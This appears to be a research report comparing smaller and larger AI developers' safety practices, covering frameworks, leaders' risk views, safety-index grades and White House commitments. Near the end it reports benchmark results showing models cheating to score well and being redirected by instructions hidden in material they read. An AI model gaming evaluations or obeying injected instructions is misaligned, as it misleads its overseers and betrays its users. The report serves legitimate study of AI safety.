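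Anthropic's rate therefore fell by more than 80% while its yearly output nearly tripled. Many of the new employees presumably sell, support or build products rather than write safety papers. A small laboratory with no customers would look better on this measure than a company with a large sales team, even if both did the same research.

### Two papers from Naver and Cohere

Smaller developers publish safety research, but much of it concerns everyday harms or languages other than English. *SQuARe* (2023), by Lee, Hong and colleagues at Naver and several universities, studies sensitive questions from people who mean no harm, such as those about divisive political issues, which a model can still answer in an offensive or one-sided way.

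The researchers had Naver's HyperCLOVA model write questions and answers based on real Korean news headlines, and people judged the results. This produced about 49,000 questions, with 42,000 acceptable answers and 46,000 unacceptable ones. Using the data to choose among a model's answers made acceptable responses significantly more common, both for HyperCLOVA and for GPT-3, a rival model from OpenAI.

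Cohere's research arm, Cohere Labs, concentrates on multilingual AI. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues asked speakers of eight languages to write prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. The speakers labelled each prompt as harmful almost anywhere or harmful mainly in a particular culture. An insult that depends on local history, for example, might mean nothing to an American tester.

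The team then trained an eight-billion-parameter model on safer answers, and on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Combining the two methods roughly halved the harmful answers without making the model noticeably worse at ordinary tasks. Training and testing in several languages matters for severe risks too, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language.

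Neither paper tests for loss of control or for help with biological weapons, so they don't fill the gap in the institute's list. But they show that a smaller developer can contribute knowledge that the largest companies have less reason to collect.

Open-weight developers also give outside researchers models to study. Interpretability research usually requires access to a model's weights, and the institute notes that Zhipu, DeepSeek and Mistral in effect provide this by releasing theirs. DeepSeek also publishes checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training, which let researchers study how a behaviour develops. Anthropic and OpenAI give their deepest access only to a few trusted testers.

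The institute found no grants or mentoring from these smaller developers for outside safety researchers. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent research on alignment, and Anthropic pays fellows to work with its researchers for four months. Open weights help universities that already have the money and computers to study them, but they don't fund researchers' salaries.

### Relying on published methods and outside testers

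A small company can reasonably argue that it doesn't need to do original safety research. Anyone can use published methods, such as OpenAI's tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, and a startup gains little by inventing its own versions. Outside specialists may also know more than the developer's staff and have less reason to reach conclusions that suit the developer. Reflection's use of outside specialists to test Beam was probably better than hiring a few biologists and hackers of its own.

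Developers that use other people's safety work still need staff to apply it. Someone must choose the tests, prepare a version of the model that does not refuse requests, recognise a suspiciously low score and retrain the model when it fails. Interpretability tools often need adapting to each new model. Reflection had outside help but still ran its own hacking tests, on software it had not tuned for the purpose.

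Monitoring how models are used requires staff every day. Zhipu told the institute that it logs all internal use of its models, keeps the records for at least 30 days and checks them for abnormal activity. If a company has a million interactions a day and its software flags one in a thousand, reviewing the alerts at five minutes each would take about ten people working full-time. A larger company would need more reviewers, but even a small one needs staff for this work, including when it relies on safety research published by others.

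The argument for relying on other organizations' safety work is strongest for a company well behind the frontier, because others have usually met the same dangers and published tests for them. The argument weakens as the company catches up, because there may be no suitable test for a model's new ability, and outside testers have limited time and many models to examine.

Papers are a poor measure of whether a small company can release a model safely. A company that publishes nothing but has ten capable people who run good tests and can delay a launch may be safer than one with a well-known research group that managers ignore. Zhipu's staff figure is more relevant to its releases than its lack of papers, though it does not show whether the Safety Center can stop a release.

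### Safe Superintelligence

SSI is hard to judge by any of these measures. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its only stated goal is to build safe superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. The company plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible "while making sure our safety always remains ahead", according to its website, quoted in Fortune (2025).

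In March 2025 SSI had about 20 employees, and its website contained little more than a 223-word mission statement. JNS reported that visiting job candidates had to leave their phones in a signal-blocking cage. By August 2026 SSI had more than 50 employees in California and Israel and had raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. It had still published no research, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 noted in *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026).

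That month, one of SSI's investors said the company was about to release its first model. SSI does not appear to have publicly released a model or published a paper since then.

Given SSI's size, its lack of published safety papers is not very surprising. At Anthropic's 2023 rate, fifty people would publish about one safety paper a year, and SSI had far fewer than fifty for much of its history. However, a larger share of SSI's staff should be working on safety, since the company says safety is its whole purpose. SSI is also unusually closed for a research startup. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 new AI laboratories, slightly more than half of which had published code.

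One defence of SSI is that it has no product, so it has no users to protect and no launch that would call for a model card. Having no product removes the danger of public misuse, but a company can still lose control of a model it uses only internally, or have it stolen.

A better defence of withholding safety research is that such research can also make AI more capable. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions, and it later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. SSI treats safety and capabilities as problems to solve together, so its safety papers could help rivals build more capable AI. If SSI believes those rivals are careless, it has a reason to keep such results private.

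If SSI found a way to make superintelligence safe but kept it secret, the method would protect people only from SSI's own systems, while other developers went on building theirs without it. Secrecy would also prevent outside researchers from checking the method for mistakes.

Globes reported that SSI's model might keep learning after its initial training by changing its weights as it reads. This is unconfirmed, but it would be another reason for openness. Tests before release would be less reliable for such a model because the version people used would gradually diverge from the one the company had tested.

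SSI was founded a month after the Seoul summit and has not joined the commitments made there, so it has not broken a promise to publish a safety framework. Without revealing how its models work, it could still explain how it measures whether safety is "ahead", what result would make it stop training, and who outside the company may check.

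## Whether leaders' views on catastrophic risk predict their companies' practices

Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence has written that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, but his company has published no safety framework. Cohere has published one, although its leaders doubt that language models threaten humanity. Two companies are weak evidence, but they give some reason to doubt the common assumption that developers are safer when their leaders worry about catastrophic risk.

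Stated exactly, the hypothesis is that companies whose leaders take catastrophic AI risk seriously do more to prevent it than other companies of similar size. Catastrophic risk here means weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks and loss of control. Four findings would count against the hypothesis:

- Companies with worried leaders publish safety frameworks no more often than companies with sceptical ones.
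- A difference in published frameworks disappears under a stricter measure of practice.
- A company's practices change while its leader's views stay the same.
- Something else, such as the law or the company's customers, explains the differences at least as well.

A fair test requires evidence of a leader's views from outside the company's safety policy. Magic's framework names several severe threats, which suggests that the company's founders, Eric Steinberger and Sebastian De Ro, take them seriously. But the framework is also the practice being tested, so using it as proof of their beliefs would be circular.

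### What the leaders have said

Arthur Mensch of Mistral has been the most dismissive of catastrophic risk. ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026) reported that in October he told the radio station France Inter that the main danger was two or three companies controlling the technology, and that AI was still software, which its operators could switch off. His latest remarks, made in Berlin around the start of November 2026, concerned dependence rather than catastrophe. According to DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*, he said Europe must build its own advanced models because the United States and China might restrict exports.

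In a television interview on 29 September, Mensch said that the American safety debate had served as cover for some competitors' negligence. He wanted better tools to contain and monitor AI agents, not a slowdown, according to *Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes entreprises mondiales*. TecnoAndroid's *Mistral AI attacca OpenAI e Anthropic* notes that he did not say the problem was invented. In February, he had called extreme risks science fiction and said the real danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea.

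Mensch has changed his mind about what AI can do. In April 2024 he said he did not believe in artificial general intelligence (AGI) and compared pursuing it to creating God, according to Al-Sibai's *Mistral CEO Says AI Companies Are Trying to Build God*. By May 2026 he was arguing that Europe had to develop AGI for its own security, and his co-founder Guillaume Lample expected AGI, or even superintelligence, very soon, according to tportal's *Šef europskog AI diva proturječi Papi*.

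Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch's view of misuse has shifted. In a 2024 interview, TIME's *Mistral AI's CEO on Microsoft and Europe’s AI Ecosystem*, he said, "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models." Two years later, he told a French commission of inquiry that modern models could orchestrate cyberattacks. He claimed that Mistral's own models could find the same flaws as Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*.

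Elon Musk of xAI has warned of catastrophe for longer than any other leader of a smaller developer. The Future of Life Institute records that he called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014 and put the chance of it going bad at 10–20% in 2024. In 2026, he told jurors in his lawsuit against OpenAI that AI "could kill us all". That September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress at the frontier, and Musk replied, "Dario is right" (The New Indian Express, *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*). The institute found no similar warnings from xAI as a company.

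Aidan Gomez of Cohere is harder to classify. *AI companies need to show their work* (Kervin, 2026) reports that he challenged predictions of doom at a conference in September 2026. Days earlier, he had written in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* that he did not downplay the risks and that AI needed guardrails. He was particularly worried that the cost of cyberattacks was falling faster than defences were improving. His co-founder Nick Frosst had been clearer in February 2026, saying that language models would not destroy humanity and that Cohere was not pursuing artificial general intelligence (BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric*).

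In October 2025, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. He was the only corporate leader from the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index to sign, although some staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, has also acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks.

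DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has been silent on extreme risks, according to the institute. He rarely speaks in public about anything, and Reuters reported in 2025 that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval. His silence is therefore not evidence that he is unconcerned.

Sutskever warned of extinction in July 2023, when he helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence. In a November 2025 podcast, he said he now placed more importance on releasing powerful AI gradually so that society could adapt. SSI had originally planned to build superintelligence before selling any product.

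Mustafa Suleyman ran Inflection when he published *The Coming Wave* in September 2023. The book argues that AI and synthetic biology could give many people the power to cause a catastrophe, and that containing these technologies is essential but extremely difficult. Mira Murati told TIME in February 2023, when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, that bad actors could misuse AI and that it was not too early to regulate it. Her remarks are too general to show how seriously she took catastrophic risk, and she made them two years before she founded Thinking Machines.

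### Concern against published frameworks

Six of these companies have leaders whose views are clear enough to sort, though Gomez is a close call. The table uses Inflection's position under Suleyman, before he left in March 2024:

| | Framework published | No framework published |
|---|---|---|
| Leader has warned of catastrophe | xAI | Zhipu, SSI, Inflection |
| Leader doubts or dismisses it | Cohere | Mistral |

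One of the four companies whose leaders were worried about catastrophic risk published a framework, as did one of the two whose leaders were sceptical. Leaders' worry therefore did not predict whether a company published a framework.

The comparison is harsh on two of the worried leaders, however. Suleyman left Inflection almost a year before the Seoul deadline, and the company's 2023 policy already let safety staff stop a launch. SSI has no public model and never promised to publish a framework. Without Inflection and SSI, one company in each row has a framework and one does not, so the comparison shows no link between leaders' views and whether their companies have a framework.

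Cohere's classification matters even more. If Gomez counts as a concerned leader because of his worries about cyberattacks, two of the five companies with concerned leaders have frameworks, and Mistral is the only company in the sceptical row. The hypothesis then appears to hold, but this result is too fragile to settle the question because it depends on how one executive's views are interpreted.

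### Musk's warnings and Cohere's scepticism

xAI fits the hypothesis only because the table counts any published framework. A company whose owner expected a serious chance of disaster should have little reason to publish its first model card six weeks late or remove the numerical limits from its framework.

One explanation is that Musk worries about AI but has an unusual idea of what would make it safe. When he introduced xAI in July 2023, he argued that an AI that tried to understand the universe would be safer because it would find humanity interesting. He has also said that training AI to be politically correct amounts to teaching it to lie. The limit on lying in xAI's 2025 framework and his wish for a less cautious chatbot both fit this view of safety.

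But the theory does not justify leaving it unclear who can stop a release. It also has little bearing on the antisemitic posts and sexualised images. These were severe failures but not catastrophic risks in the sense used here, and a leader who fears extinction can still neglect such immediate harms.

Cohere's practices match its leaders' views more closely than the table suggests. Its leaders doubt the more extreme predictions about AI risk, and its framework omits those risks to concentrate on security and business use. Gomez's essay has the same emphasis, since it describes banking, telecommunications and defence, where Cohere has customers, as high-stakes settings. The leaders' views therefore predict what the framework contains better than they predict whether the company would publish one.

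Mensch's views also match Mistral's practice more closely when the risk of cyberattacks is considered separately from the risk of extinction. By the time Mistral gave security specialists early access to Large 4, he had acknowledged that models could help attackers. He still dismissed loss of control, and Mistral has not published a plan for it. His argument that operators can switch AI off is weak for a company that publishes its models' weights, because each operator can switch off only its own copy.

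### A stricter measure of practice

A framework that sets no limits is weak evidence that a company is cautious. A stricter test would require published thresholds for severe risks and a rule for halting development when a model reaches one. Cohere's framework has neither, and no version of xAI's has had both.

All six companies fail this test, whatever their leaders believe. Based on METR's December 2025 comparison, G42 and Magic pass, but there is too little independent evidence here of what their leaders think. Worried leaders have not been enough to produce strong rules, but the test cannot show whether such leaders help.

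Grades allow a finer comparison. The Future of Life Institute's index covers four of the smaller developers, although two of its six categories, on existential safety and information sharing, partly reward what a company or its leaders say about extreme risks. The last column gives the average of the other four categories, with the published letter grades converted to points:

| Company | Leader's public position | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Average of the four other categories |
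|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Concerned | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| xAI | Concerned | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek | Silent | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Mistral | Dismissive | 0.33 | 0.00 |

This is the order the hypothesis predicts, and it stays the same when the two categories are removed. It is the best evidence for the hypothesis among smaller developers, but it is still weak, because a random ordering of the four companies would put the two with concerned leaders in the top two places one time in six.

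The reviewers saw each leader's statements along with the rest of the evidence, so they may have graded companies more generously if the leaders shared their fears. Zhipu was the only one of the four companies to answer the institute's survey, and its marks partly reflect Chinese regulation. All four scored very badly, and their ranking is based on small differences.

### Other explanations

An open-weight strategy predicts the lack of a safety framework better than a leader's opinions do. Mistral, Zhipu and DeepSeek all release their main models openly, and none has published a framework, though their leaders' positions on catastrophic risk range from dismissal to silence to support for a ban on superintelligence. Open release also makes some parts of a framework harder to write. But it doesn't rule one out, since Cohere and Meta have each published a framework as well as the weights of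 several models.

Regulation explains much of the timing of companies' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. These companies faced the same laws, though their leaders had expressed very different views on catastrophic risk. xAI's practices also seem to have improved in 2026 while Musk's opinions stayed much the same, which counts against any simple link between leaders' views and company practices. Regulation explains less well why Mistral, which is based in the EU, has not published a comparable framework, though it may have given one to the regulator privately.

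Business customers probably shaped both Cohere's framework and its leaders' opinions. Frosst told BetaKit that customers' return on AI had always been a focus for the company. A founder who works mostly with banks will hear more about data leaks than about pandemics. If customers shaped both, the leaders' views and the company's policy can agree without one having caused the other.

Money and closeness to the frontier are weaker predictors of whether a company has published a safety framework. Zhipu and Mistral could easily pay for one but have not published one, while Magic wrote one as a small startup. xAI competes near the frontier and has a framework, but so does Cohere, which has chosen smaller models tailored to businesses and is much further from the frontier than Zhipu.

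### Few companies and interested speakers

With six companies and at least five rival explanations, almost any account will fit some of the facts. Adding the largest developers would give more cases, but their size would make it harder to isolate the effect of leaders' beliefs. The companies are also not independent cases, because they influence one another and several wrote their frameworks to meet the same Seoul deadline.

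The leaders' statements are unreliable because nearly all of them suit the speaker's business. According to ABC Color, Mensch says large companies emphasise risks to limit competition. Mistral would lose customers if strict rules favoured those companies, and it sells the monitoring and containment tools he recommends. Musk made his courtroom warning while suing a competitor. His support for a slowdown could also help xAI, which trails the two industry leaders, as Cyprus Mail's *Not AI doom* (2026) notes.

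Gomez attacked Amodei's call to loosen competition rules so that AI companies could work together on safety. He called the large developers' plan a cartel and compared it with the American credit-rating system. In 1975 the government recognised three rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and later gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities. The comparison is a good argument against letting companies choose and pay their own examiners. Cohere would also benefit if the plan were rejected, because under it Cohere would have to follow rules written by its larger competitors.

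Karadeglia and Lord (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that Gomez proposed that the public and governments should set the solutions in consultation with industry. He, Mensch and Musk each have a motive for what they say, which makes their statements weaker evidence of what they believe, though it does not make the statements wrong.

A statement is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests. Zhang's signature is the best example, because a ban on superintelligence would restrict his company. But no government was preparing such a ban when he signed, so signing carried little risk for him.

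### The gap between words and conduct

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that the commercial conduct and legislative positions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI fell short of their leaders' reassuring messages about safety. For example, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke regularly about extreme risks, while an industry association that includes Google opposed a safety bill in Illinois.

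OpenAI's record was more mixed. The company endorsed the Illinois bill, but its co-founder Greg Brockman had helped start a political group that opposes rules such as compulsory safety testing before release. OpenAI says it does not fund such groups directly. Reviewers saw a gap between Musk's warnings and what xAI said and did.

Leaders' beliefs may still affect their companies' practices despite this finding. Hassabis may mean what he says but have limited control over Google's lobbying. Another leader may fear AI but think it safer to build it first than to leave it to a competitor. A third may exaggerate his concern to reassure regulators. All three cases would produce the same gap between what leaders say and what their companies do, so the gap shows only that leaders' statements are a poor measure of their beliefs and an unreliable guide to their companies' practices.

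The hypothesis is also about differences between companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind ranked second and third in the institute's index, so a company can do less about catastrophic risk than its leader's statements imply and still do more than a company whose leader makes no such statements.

A change of leader at one company would be a better test, because the company's size and products would stay roughly the same. The closest example is Meta, where Alexandr Wang became chief AI officer in 2025. Wang had previously warned that superintelligence could help rogue groups engineer biological weapons and attack critical infrastructure. After he arrived, Meta added loss of control to its framework and rose from sixth to fourth in the index. But Mark Zuckerberg remained chief executive and new laws were approaching, so it is impossible to separate Wang's influence from the regulators'.

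## Measured differences between smaller and larger developers

The index that graded Zhipu, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral also graded five larger companies, and the four smaller developers did much worse in 2026. But the nine companies also differ in nationality, openness and willingness to answer questions, and each of these predicts the grades about as well as size does.

### How the 2026 index works

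For its summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute examined nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. It chose them mainly for their positions on a public leaderboard of AI models on 11 April 2026 and for their continued investment, and made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek kept its place although it had no model in the top ten at the time. The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June from company documents, research papers, news reports, benchmarks and a 35-question survey.

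Seven outside researchers and governance specialists then graded the companies. Each took the domains closest to their own expertise and decided how much weight each indicator deserved. They judged the companies against fixed standards, not against one another. The institute turned the letter grades into numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them first within each domain and then across all six. The table sets the results beside those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which did not cover Mistral:

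| Developer | Group | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Larger | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Larger | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Larger | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | Larger | 1.10 | 1.32 | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Smaller | 1.12 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba | Larger | 0.98 | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | Smaller | 1.17 | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | Smaller | 1.02 | 0.47 | No |
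| Mistral | Smaller | None | 0.33 | No |

### The comparison by size

In July 2026 the five larger companies averaged 1.83 points and the four smaller ones 0.58, a difference of more than a full letter grade. Most of the difference is due to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which averaged 2.32. Meta and Alibaba averaged 1.10, about half a point above the smaller group, though both have far more money than Mistral or DeepSeek. Zhipu, one of the smaller developers, scored 0.01 points higher than Alibaba.

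xAI could belong in either group, since SpaceX had bought it four months before the institute stopped collecting evidence. If it counts as a large company, the larger group's average falls to 1.63 and the smaller group's to 0.56. The gap shrinks to 1.07 but doesn't disappear. Without the three leaders, the larger group would then consist of Meta, Alibaba and xAI, with an average of 0.95.

Among the companies below the top three, the smaller developers scored slightly higher than the larger ones in the December edition. xAI, Zhipu and DeepSeek averaged 1.10, while Meta and Alibaba averaged 1.04. Seven months later, the same three smaller developers averaged 0.67. The five larger companies averaged 1.83 in both editions, so the gap widened entirely because the smaller developers' scores fell.

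Some of that fall reflects events in between, above all Grok's sexualised images. But the institute also added one indicator on major incidents and another on military use, a new reviewer joined the panel, and xAI stopped answering the survey. Zhipu fell from D+ to F for risk assessment but rose from D to C- for current harms. It is therefore hard to say how much worse any of the three companies had really become.

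*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), which announced the December grades, contrasts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a group of "stragglers" that includes Meta and Alibaba alongside xAI, Zhipu and DeepSeek. The institute does not divide the industry by size, and its grouping fits the scores of both editions better than a division by size would.

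The index also leaves out Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere, four of the five smaller developers that had published a safety framework by December 2025. Of the smaller companies it covers, only xAI has one. Including G42, whose framework contained everything on METR's checklist, would probably have raised the group's grade for safety frameworks. The average of 0.58 is based on only four companies, three of which release their main models openly, so it is weak evidence about a company like Cohere that sells to businesses.

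### Differences between the six domains

The published letter grades, converted back to numbers, show where the smaller developers lose most ground:

| Domain | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Meta and Alibaba | Zhipu, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.30 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Current harms | 2.23 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Safety frameworks | 2.33 | 1.20 | 0.43 |
| Existential safety | 1.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
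| Governance and accountability | 2.23 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Information sharing | 2.90 | 1.15 | 0.85 |

Meta and Alibaba's lead over the smaller four is largest in governance, which covers a company's legal structure and how it treats whistleblowers. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Zhipu and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation there. Meta earned a D+ because it had shared details of a whistleblowing policy. It could therefore outscore companies with no policy and no known cases of retaliation, even though reviewers criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent.

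The current harms domain depends more on how products behave, since it includes benchmark results and real incidents. Zhipu and Alibaba received a C-, Meta received a D-, and xAI and Mistral failed. Meta's grade was partly due to its record on children's safety, which had led to a $375 million jury verdict.

More recent tests by Gray Swan, the security company that attacked Beam for Reflection, also show no neat divide by company size. In December 2026 it launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. On one that measures how often a model cheats to get a good score, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Open models from Zhipu and Moonshot were among the worst, but so were Nvidia's.

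On another benchmark, attackers hid instructions in material that the model was reading. They succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia. Google's result was one of the best on this benchmark, but a different Google model had one of the worst results on the other. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings, though it also develops benchmarks with Nvidia.

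### Explanations other than size

Sorting the nine companies by whether they answered the survey gives the same averages as sorting them by size:

| How the companies are sorted | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger or smaller | 1.83 | 0.58 | 1.25 |
| Larger or smaller, with xAI as larger | 1.63 | 0.56 | 1.07 |
| Answered the survey or did not | 1.83 | 0.58 | 1.25 |
| American or not | 1.78 | 0.64 | 1.15 |

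The match is partly a coincidence, because the two groupings differ only in where they put Zhipu and Alibaba, whose scores are almost equal. Even so, the index cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of replying. A company that replies can supply evidence it hasn't published elsewhere. It may also already care more about safety, or just have staff free to fill in a long form.

Replying to the survey also earns credit directly, as one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which was the institute's own project. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, these two together could change an overall score by at most 0.14 points. That is far too little to explain the gap, so any larger effect of the survey must come through the extra evidence.

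The institute's campaigning is another reason for caution. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI regulation, which it advertises beside Cumming's announcement of the grades. Axios notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. They may give more weight to plans for superintelligence than a bank or a hospital would. But no company scored above D+ for existential safety, so that domain contributed little to the gap between large and small companies. Removing it would raise the leaders' averages and widen the gap.

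Openness and nationality cannot be separated in this sample because the four companies outside the United States (Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral) are also the four that release many of their models with open weights and had no safety framework. Meta has also published weights, but counting it as an open developer changes the averages only slightly, to 0.77 for open companies and 1.90 for closed ones.

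Mistral blames its low grade on the index's method. It told the French news agency AFP, as it told Axios, that the index penalises open models, and added that the company complies with the EU's AI Act, according to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*.

Mistral's criticism is valid for some of the 37 indicators. One covers whether a company stops customers from training away a model's safeguards, which no developer can do once it has published the weights. Another covers watermarking, which someone running a model on their own computer can often switch off. Most of the others don't depend on how a company releases its models. An open developer can publish a framework, protect whistleblowers and hire outside testers as easily as a closed one. The index also gives some credit for open weights as a form of support for outside research.

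AFP also noted that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which release many open models, all ranked above Mistral. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the agency that his staff had contacted Mistral many times without getting an answer to the survey, and that he had expected more from a European company.

Size appears to make no difference within China, since Zhipu and Alibaba tie and only DeepSeek scores lower. In the United States, the large companies average 2.07, while xAI, the only smaller developer, scores 0.65. But a shortage of money explains xAI's low score less well than it explains the scores of the other smaller developers.

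A company's distance from the frontier may also matter. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the most capable models and have the most to test for, while Mistral and DeepSeek are further behind. xAI is again an exception, because it has competed near the frontier and still failed. Nine companies are too few to control for all these factors reliably.

### Promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the 16 companies that accepted the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2024. The study divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for weaknesses or pays outsiders to report flaws. It counted only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator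 pairs, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

On average, companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain this difference, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. They suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

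Inflection scored 37%, while the other six early signers averaged 74%. Cohere, which signed in September, scored 43%. Inflection and Cohere are the only smaller frontier developers in the study, unless one counts Stability AI, which is best known for image generators and also scored 37%.

These results fit the view that smaller developers lag, but several rich companies did little better or even worse. Nvidia scored 50%, and Apple, which signed only in July 2024, finished far below Cohere. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, separates high scorers from low scorers better than size does. Its six members (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) took the top six places, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The Forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, which may have helped its members. But its members also have the largest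 frontier programmes, so the study cannot show whether joining improved their conduct.

Inflection outscored most of the large companies on one indicator, which measured whether trust and safety teams had real power. Only Inflection and Google earned the point, Inflection because it built safety checks into its pre-launch process. But almost all of Inflection's staff had left for Microsoft nine months before the study's cut-off date. The researchers could credit the company for a published procedure without knowing whether it still had the staff to carry it out.

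The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give an average score of 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their detailed results. The averages differ because Palantir, a data-analysis company, gets no points in the first and all three in the second. At least ten of the 16 companies scored zero, including the smaller developers Cohere and Inflection and the larger companies Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67%.

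A zero here means that the researchers found no published evidence of the measures; the company may still have protected its weights. Several signatories barely develop models, and describing defences in too much detail may help someone steal the weights. Still, every measure on the list appeared in at least one company's public documents, so the others could probably have said more without much danger.

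### Do weaker models need fewer precautions?

A smaller developer could accept all these figures and still argue that it needs fewer precautions than OpenAI because its weaker model can do less harm. Magic's coding trigger, METR's template for developers behind the frontier and the EU's compute threshold are all based on this reasoning, which is sound in principle. If a model cannot write a working cyberattack, safeguards to stop it from doing so waste a startup's money.

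The July 2023 version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which exempted the next model from a company a year behind the leaders. The September version, which Cohere signed, required such a company to test every new model that was more powerful than its own previous best.

The September version is more useful because a general ranking is a poor guide to particular dangers. Reflection's Beam, for example, led its open rivals on only one of four biology tests. A developer that relied on its overall position would have missed this. Some severe harms don't require a leading model. The *International AI Safety Report* reported in a November 2025 update that altered open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

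The argument also depends on a weaker model staying well behind. Bengio and colleagues put the lag of open models at less than a year and said it had shortened. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at about four months, and the UK AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in its hacking tests. These figures are for the best open models, and others are further behind. The lag can also differ by skill, as CAISI's longer overall estimate for DeepSeek V4 suggests.

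In early April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to only a few organisations so that they could fix thousands of software flaws the model had found, according to Boursorama. If open models caught up four to seven months later, anyone could have downloaded a model with similar hacking skills between early August and early November. These dates are illustrative, because a lag measured on older models may not hold for the next ones. A lag of this length would give defenders a few months at most, and a startup about the same time to hire specialists, build tests and decide what result would stop a release.

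Trailing the leaders therefore justifies running fewer expensive tests today, but not going without a plan, because a follower can read about the dangers of its own next model in the leaders' current system cards. That should make the plan easier to write. Naver's old quarterly review would have suited such short lags better than the EU Code's minimum of one review a year.

Open release weakens the argument further, because a developer that has underestimated its model cannot recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have tried to make models "unlearn" harmful knowledge, but that further training on fewer than 100 examples can bring it back. An open-weight developer therefore needs less protection for a weaker model, but it must be more certain that the model is weak and will stay weak if someone retrains it.

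### Publishing less, doing less and posing more risk

The claim that smaller developers are worse at safety may mean that they publish less about safety, that they do less safety work, or that their models are more dangerous. The figures support the first meaning much better than the other two.

Smaller companies near the frontier publish less than the largest ones by several independent counts. They score lower in Stanford's transparency index, fewer of them kept their Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, and none scored above a D for information sharing in the 2026 safety index. But Alibaba also received a D and Meta a D+. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish more than everyone else, including well-funded rivals.

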